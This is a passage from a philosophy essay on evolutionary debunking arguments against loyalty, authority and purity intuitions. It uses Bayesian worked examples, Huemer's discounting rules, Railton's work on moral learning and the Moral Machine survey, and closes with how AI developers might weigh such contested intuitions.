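Boyd and Richerson observe that people who can coordinate to punish those who don't help the group can also punish people for anything else, including wearing the wrong clothes. A group that has learned to shame deserters can shame people who eat the wrong fish, and its members then have a good reason to avoid the fish, whether or not it is dangerous. Some purity rules might therefore be by-products of people's ability to enforce rules in general, and need not protect anyone from disease or help the group against its rivals.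 This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, it would count against the rules, because their content would be close to accidental.

Sacred ceremonies show that binding practices can also unite people from groups that otherwise live apart. Singh and Glowacki mention the *choma*, a six-week initiation for which the Ju/'hoansi gathered young men from 100 kilometres around. The Arrernte of central Australia met for more than four months to initiate members and honour their totemic ancestors, and people sometimes came from other tribes. If people developed their sense of the sacred partly on these occasions, then purity intuitions may have widened the group they identified with as well as marking off outsiders. But we know only that these people met, and we don't know how they felt about anyone who defiled the rites.

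The infection and boundary accounts make different predictions about neighbours. Two peoples in the same valley face the same diseases, so if purity rules protect against infection, their rules should be similar. If the rules mark membership, the two peoples should differ most where they have most contact and most reason to tell each other apart. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing neighbouring peoples, though they would have to allow for neighbours copying one another.

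### Whether the critic needs a particular story

These uncertainties may not matter. Kahane holds that a debunking argument needs only to show that a belief has some origin unrelated to its truth, and that it makes little difference which one. If we know that a man chose his belief about the mayor by tossing a coin or rolling a die, we can dismiss it without finding out which. A critic might likewise say that loyalty spread through war, hunting or accident, and that none of these has anything to do with moral truth.

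This works only if every plausible origin is off-track, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about whether they all are. Suppose a woman accepts Sterelny and Fraser's view that moral truths are truths about how people can cooperate stably and on fair terms. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that loyalty spread because it helped groups defeat their neighbours, and a 60 per cent chance that it spread because it helped people share work and settle disputes. By her standard the second origin is at least partly on track. She has a serious reason for doubt, like Blake, who learned that half the participants in her experiment had seen misleading cues. Evidence about caribou drives or ancient massacres should strengthen or weaken that doubt. The same evidence is irrelevant for someone who thinks that moral truth has nothing to do with cooperation, because both origins are then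 equally off-track.

Kahane's point also assumes that the intuition has some evolutionary explanation and isn't just something people worked out. He acknowledges that this is an ambitious empirical claim. Evidence that foragers fought, or that students keep track of basketball teams, makes an evolutionary explanation of loyalty possible, but it doesn't show that natural selection explains why someone condemns the diplomat whose sale changed nothing.

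The point does not extend to the argument from mismatch, which depends on the details of the evolutionary story. A critic who doesn't know whether our ancestors lived in bands of 25 or peoples of 3,000, or whether they had rulers, can't say how far our conditions differ from theirs. Whatever the details, nobody in the Pleistocene had to decide about nuclear weapons or a carbon tax, but that difference casts as much doubt on intuitions about care and fairness as on those about loyalty.

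### Findings that would help

For loyalty, the most useful experiment would combine the basketball method with moral judgement. Participants could read about a man who secretly helps another group, either during a conflict or during a shared project such as building a dam. His own group would lose the same amount in both versions. If loyalty intuitions evolved mainly for conflict, people should condemn him more in the conflict version, across societies with very different experiences of war. If they condemn him equally, loyalty looks more like a general response to people who depend on one another. Testing young children, who have had less time to learn about sides, would help show whether the disposition is inborn or learned.

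For ancestral war, researchers need a sample of Pleistocene skeletons that doesn't favour sites already famous for violence. It would show how often people died from weapons, though not how many attackers they faced. For authority, the most telling find would be very old graves of small children with rich goods. Small children can't have earned high rank, so such graves would suggest that they inherited it. A few scattered examples would show only that inherited rank occurred occasionally, whereas natural selection needs conditions that last or keep recurring.

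Some of the history is probably lost. As *Whither dominance?* puts it, "Behavior does not fossilize", apart from traces such as footprints and marks on bone. A spear point in a rib shows that somebody killed a man, but not whether his companions thought it would be wrong to run away. The feelings a debunker wants to explain leave no such trace. Even with a complete record of ancient wars and chiefs, he would have to infer what people felt about traitors from what they had reason to feel.

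## How much weight a suspect intuition should keep, for people and for AI systems

Nobody can recover what early humans felt about traitors, so a critic of loyalty intuitions will seldom be sure that rivalry between groups explains them. If she thinks rivalry is a likely or partial explanation, she has a reason to trust the intuitions less, but not to ignore them. This fits Kahane's view that partial evolutionary influence lowers a belief's justification in proportion. He doesn't give a method for working out the proportion, but probability theory does.

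### A feeling as evidence

Suppose a woman reads about an act, has no idea whether it was wrong, and puts the probability at 0.5. Then she feels that it was a betrayal. How much the feeling should change her estimate depends on how often she has it about wrong acts and how often she has it about innocent ones. In this invented example, she has it about 90 per cent of wrong acts and 30 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 100 of each, she will have the feeling about 120 acts, 90 of which are wrong, so it should raise her probability to 90/120, or 0.75.

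Now suppose that rivalry between groups has made her quick to see betrayal, and she has the feeling about 80 per cent of innocent acts. Of the 170 acts she condemns, 90 are wrong, so her feeling raises the probability that an act is wrong to only 0.53. Concern for suffering can misfire too. A father who watches a nurse vaccinate his screaming child may feel that she is being cruel. If he has this feeling about 60 per cent of innocent acts, it raises the probability to 0.6.

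| Feeling | Wrong acts condemned, out of 100 | Innocent acts condemned, out of 100 | Probability that a condemned act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty, distorted by rivalry | 90 | 80 | 0.53 |
| Care, over-sensitive | 90 | 60 | 0.60 |
| No connection with wrongness | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

By Bayes's theorem, we update the odds that the act is wrong by multiplying them by the ratio of the two rates. That ratio is 3 for the undistorted feeling, 1.5 for the father's and 1.125 for the distorted loyalty. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the feeling is no evidence at all. A completely off-track process would behave this way, so a successful debunking argument of the usual kind puts an intuition's ratio at 1. A suspect intuition can also have any ratio above 1, and so keep some weight as evidence.

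The critic doesn't have to be certain about the intuition's history. If she thinks there is an even chance that rivalry distorted the woman's feeling, she should expect 55 per cent of innocent acts to provoke it, halfway between 30 and 80. The probability then comes to 0.62. Better evidence about ancient warfare would raise or lower this figure.

The woman's other reasons also affect how much confidence she loses when she learns that her feeling is suspect. If the act broke a diplomat's oath, the woman might start at 0.9 before she feels anything. An undistorted feeling would take her to 0.96 and a distorted one to 0.91, so she loses little. She loses much more in the case of the ordinary citizen who finds the papers on a train, because there the woman has almost no other reasons to go on.

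The absence of an over-sensitive feeling can be useful evidence. With her distorted loyalty, the woman doesn't react to 10 wrong acts and 20 innocent ones, so if she feels nothing, the probability that the act was wrong falls to a third. If even an ardent patriot sees no betrayal in what a diplomat did, that is a fairly good reason to think there wasn't one.

### Where the error rates come from

All these results depend on error rates that nobody has measured without first assuming a moral view. A list of 100 acts might contain 30 harmful betrayals, 30 harmless ones and 40 acts in which nobody betrays anyone. Suppose a patriot condemns all 60 betrayals and nothing else. A critic who thinks harmless betrayals are innocent will say that the patriot condemned 30 of the 70 innocent acts, or 43 per cent. A defender of loyalty who agrees with the critic about every fact in the study will say that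 the patriot made no mistakes.

Consistency reasoning can set a minimum on how many of a person's verdicts are mistaken. Suppose the patriot gives different verdicts on his own country's diplomat and a rival's in 60 of 100 matched pairs. If it makes no moral difference whose diplomat it is, at least 60 of his 200 verdicts are mistaken. That condition is a moral assumption too, though many patriots would accept it.

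Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, uses a science-fiction story to show how the lack of an independent check can undermine a belief. Explorers meet aliens who feel obliged to stay out of certain forests, and whose only reason is that the forests are forbidden. The explorers find lead under the trees and conjecture that it was once radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' eggs and sperm, so that natural selection favoured those who felt they had to keep away. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this, they are no longer justified in believing that they ought to stay out. They can't test their sense of the forbidden, because they have no other way to detect what is forbidden.

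Koon thinks human beings are in the same position with the whole of morality, if moral truths are independent of our minds. He says we have no more trustworthy faculty that could confirm our moral sense. He treats this as a reason to give up mind-independent moral truth, not morality. For anyone who still accepts such truth, the point about error rates is that the gap between 0.53 for loyalty and 0.6 for care comes entirely from numbers I made up. If I had given care the 80 per cent and loyalty the 60, care would have come out worse. A critic who wants to discount loyalty more heavily has to defend her numbers without relying on care intuitions to judge loyalty.

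### Huemer's rules for discounting

Michael Huemer, who thinks that the felt duty to obey governments is an illusion, nevertheless believes that all moral knowledge rests on intuitions in the end. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, accepts that culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort many of them. But he points out that each of these biases pushes in a predictable direction, so we can tell which intuitions it might have produced. A court keeps the defendant's relatives off the jury without having to prove that they would be unfair. Huemer wants to treat intuitions in a similar way, and gives four rules:

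1. Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't put great weight on any one of them.
2. Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong only to your own culture, or that praise your own society's practices and condemn other societies'.
3. Distrust intuitions in favour of specific behaviour that would have helped people reproduce, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
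4. Distrust intuitions that favour you over others.

Binding intuitions do badly under these rules. Huemer's examples of beliefs that look like products of natural selection include the beliefs that devotion to one's own society above others is a virtue and that incest is wrong even between informed, consenting adults. He also thinks biology has probably shaped attitudes to social hierarchy. He would reject nearly all conventional views on sexual morality, except where they simply apply general principles of benevolence and respect. One of his reasons is that Americans condemn homosexuality much more harshly than people did in ancient Greece, and polygamy much more harshly than people did in imperial China.

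Intuitions about care are open to the same doubt. Huemer's main example of a philosopher who already reasons this way is Singer, who defends some infanticide. Singer suggests that we feel horror at it partly because evolution made us protective of babies, partly because babies are small and appealing, and partly because of our culture, since Plato and Aristotle accepted the killing of deformed infants. Huemer agrees that this horror should count for little against an otherwise good moral theory. Many critics of binding intuitions will not want to go that far, but they then need a reason to apply Huemer's rules to intuitions about loyalty and not to intuitions about babies.

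The second and third rules are hard to satisfy together. An intuition found in only one culture fails the second, but one found in every culture is more likely to have evolved, which puts it at risk of failing the third. The intuitions most likely to pass both are those that nearly everybody has and that never helped anyone have children. Huemer thinks *formal intuitions* fit this description. These limit how moral judgements can fit together, without implying that any particular thing is good or bad. For example, if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third.

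Formal intuitions can conflict with intuitions about loyalty. Huemer describes a person who can do two things, each of which harms one individual slightly and benefits another by more, so that both individuals gain if the person does both. We can adapt this to a woman who is a citizen of two countries and knows a secret of each. Passing either secret to the other country harms its owner by 1 unit and benefits the other country by 2, so if she passes both, each country is 1 unit better off. Suppose loyalty makes each disclosure wrong. Huemer finds it plausible that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. It would then be wrong for her to pass both secrets, even though this leaves both countries better off. A defender of loyalty can reject the formal principle, or say that the second disclosure changes what the first one was. Huemer mentions similar replies to his own case and leaves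 them open.

He concedes that formal intuitions can't produce a whole morality, so we still need the others. To show that unreliable intuitions can be useful together, he imagines a detective who questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Four each report a different number plate for the getaway car, and the other two both report a fifth. Most witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident in the plate the two gave, because the chance that two would hit on the same wrong plate at random is about one in 145 million.

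The same thing happens with weak moral feelings. If ten people independently have the distorted feeling of betrayal from the earlier example, the odds that the act was wrong rise to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 0.76, which is as good as one person's undistorted feeling. But unlike the detective's witnesses, who had no chance to talk to each other, ten compatriots went to similar schools and inherited similar dispositions. If a single bias leads people to admire soldiers, despise deserters and suspect foreigners, these judgements will fit together even if all are mistaken. So agreement among people with different histories matters much more than the number of people who agree.

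Huemer's rules identify intuitions that might be biased, but don't measure the bias. If rivalry made the woman react to 35 per cent of innocent acts instead of 30, her feeling would still bring her confidence that an act was wrong to 0.72, so it would be a mistake to treat the feeling as worthless. A juror who is the defendant's cousin may also be right about the case. A court can replace him with someone who has no ties to the defendant, but everyone has ties to some group.

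### Railton and learned intuitions

Railton (2014) gives a reason to think that bias may be smaller than Huemer fears. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, he objects to psychologists who trace moral intuitions to fast, push-button emotional responses. In his main example, as Greene retells it, a defence lawyer has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her sense that she was losing them summed up years of experience that she could not have put into words.

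Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, connects this with research on how animals learn. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity replays the routes and includes shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton infers that such learning produces models of the world as well as habits. A habit can outlast its purpose, as when he flips the cellar switch on his way down to replace the dead bulb, whereas a model is updated as soon as he learns a new fact. If moral feelings come from models, experience may have been correcting them all along.

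Railton tested this idea informally on his ethics students. In most of the stories, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can wave the five off the track, but another man will see you and step onto it. In another, you can beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. A different story has a suicide bomber running at your crowded bus, and you can stop him only by pushing a fellow passenger onto him, killing both.

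| What you could do to save five people | Students who said you should | Students who would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards one man | 85% | 18% |
| Wave to the five | 87% | 13% |
| Push a large man off a footbridge | 41% | 78% |
| Beckon to a large man | 42% | 79% |
| Push a passenger onto the bomber | 70% | 20% |

Waving and beckoning are almost the same movement, and neither involves force, yet the students judged them very differently. Railton suggests that they were imagining what sort of person could bring himself to do each. Although 41 per cent had said that you should push the man off the bridge, no student would have trusted a friend more for doing it. The polls are weak evidence, because only 33 to 45 students answered each question and they saw one another's results. Railton says the polls are no substitute for experiments,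 but he also cites studies in which people who would push the man scored higher on measures of psychopathy.

This may be what happens when people hear about the diplomat. Someone who sells her country's secrets when it does no harm might well sell them when it does, and her colleagues would be sensible not to trust her with another. The feeling that she is a traitor could be quite a reliable sign of her character but a poor sign that this sale was wrong. It has separate error rates for the two questions, and experience may have trained it on only one of them. Greene makes a similar criticism of intuitions about strange hypothetical cases, which he says give "the right answers to the wrong questions".

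Another of Railton's polls suggests a way to tell shallow intuitions from deep ones. He asked students whether designers should program a driverless car to hit a wall, killing its passenger, if that would save five pedestrians. Only 38 per cent said yes. He then asked whose point of view they had taken, and two thirds had imagined themselves in the car. When he repeated the question, 57 per cent said yes, and a week later 63 per cent did. Simply considering another point of view had changed some students' minds. The same test could apply to loyalty intuitions. A man outraged at a spy could imagine being a citizen of the country the spy served. He would have a reason to give his outrage less weight if it faded and more if it survived.

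A defender of binding intuitions can't simply adopt Railton's optimism. For him, learning is distinctively moral if it leads people to judge in ways that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority, that take account of harm and benefit, and that guide what they do. He thinks people with very different moral theories share these standards. But a feeling that my country comes first is not impartial, and a feeling that elders deserve obedience as elders depends on special authority. People may learn such feelings through long experience, but by Railton's standards that isn't moral learning. A conservative could fairly object that the standards leave out much of what most people have meant by morality.

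*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers who appeal to them still need to give reasons to trust those particular intuitions. A lawyer can learn from verdicts, but a patriot's feedback comes mostly from his own side.

### Screening public intuitions

Governments have to set policy before philosophers agree on error rates. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for deciding which public intuitions should shape policy. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people worldwide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected over 40 million data points. People preferred to save more lives, younger lives, and humans over animals.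 They also preferred to spare the law-abiding over law-breakers and people of high social status over those of low status, and these two preferences look like authority intuitions. In Eastern countries the preference for the law-abiding was stronger than the preference for the young.

In the first stage of the procedure, officials "launder" the data. They remove answers that depend on the wording of a question or on passing moods, check that the sample represents the population, and where possible compare what people say with what they do. They also remove some preferences no matter how popular they are. Savulescu and colleagues say, for example, that officials should ignore even a strong preference for saving one's own ethnic group.

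In the second stage, a panel tests the remaining intuitions against several moral theories that philosophers take seriously. An intuition gains weight with each theory that supports it. The preference for saving more lives does well because it is supported by utilitarians and by contractualists, who ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know which of those involved they would be. The preference for saving women over men fails because neither of these theories supports it, nor does a Kantian ethics of equal dignity. Preferences based on age or disability need more argument and evidence. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where the theories disagree about an intuition.

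This is a practical version of graded discounting, and it avoids leaving policy to a few philosophers, whose intuitions may be as odd as anyone's. But the choice of theories largely determines which intuitions pass. All three theories start from the interests or dignity of individuals, so a binding intuition can pass only if someone can restate it in those terms. A preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians might pass, because people who didn't know who they would be could want a rule that rewards waiting for the green light. The feeling that defiling a shrine is wrong would be harder to restate this way. Savulescu and colleagues could reply that they also want officials to balance these theories against principles the public accepts, since a policy that nobody recognizes as fair would lack legitimacy.

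They are less clear about compatriots. They expect many people to prefer saving compatriots over tourists, but the favouritism they expressly reject is by ethnicity, religion and sex. A government might owe its own citizens more in some matters, such as pensions, and still be wrong to program cars to hit foreigners rather than citizens.

A referendum would be a simpler way to consult the public, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu find that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasons behind people's votes. Their paper, *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compares the two methods using the question of whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their treatment. The reasons behind a vote matter a great deal for suspect intuitions, because a vote to favour the law-abiding could express either concern for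 safety or contempt for offenders.

### AI systems

Companies that build AI systems face a similar choice about which human intuitions their products should follow. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks that responsible development depends largely on whether these systems can become reliably sensitive to the ethically relevant features of situations, actions and people. The Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* also discusses how a system could learn morality in a way that people would broadly endorse. Binding intuitions make both aims harder because people disagree about whether rank, nationality or sacredness is ethically relevant.

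There is a good argument for AI systems to discount at least some of these intuitions. People in rival countries may use the same system, and if it adopted each user's loyalties, it would tell both sides that a disputed island was theirs and leave them further apart. A system's moral judgments are also not independent evidence, because it learned from human writing. It may condemn the diplomat only because the people it learned from did. But this applies just as much to its judgments that favor care.

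The main argument against teaching an AI system to distrust these intuitions is political. Conservatives tend to give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do, and the Moral Machine experiment found that respect for the law counts for more in some regions than in others. A company that trained its system this way would be taking one side in those disagreements, and could influence a great many people who never agreed to it. If Haidt is right about what communities lose without binding morality, they might be harmed in ways the company never sees.

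Leaving the intuitions alone wouldn't be neutral, though. A car that copied the Moral Machine's respondents would spare a rich executive before a homeless man. A company could instead discount only reactions that change when the two sides swap places, whether the favoured side is a nation, a church or a progressive cause. Conservatives and liberals could both accept that rule, but it wouldn't help with the man who ate his toe, because that case has no sides to swap. In such cases an AI system could explain why some people think he did wrong and others don't, without giving its own verdict.

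Savulescu and colleagues also want people to collect and audit the decisions that driverless cars actually make. If the decisions make no sense by our best ethical theories, they say, we should conclude that the algorithm is faulty. Such an audit would catch a car that valued executives over the homeless. But if the auditors' theories give no weight to loyalty or reverence, the auditors will count every concession to those intuitions as a fault, so conservatives would have good reason to ask who chose the theories.
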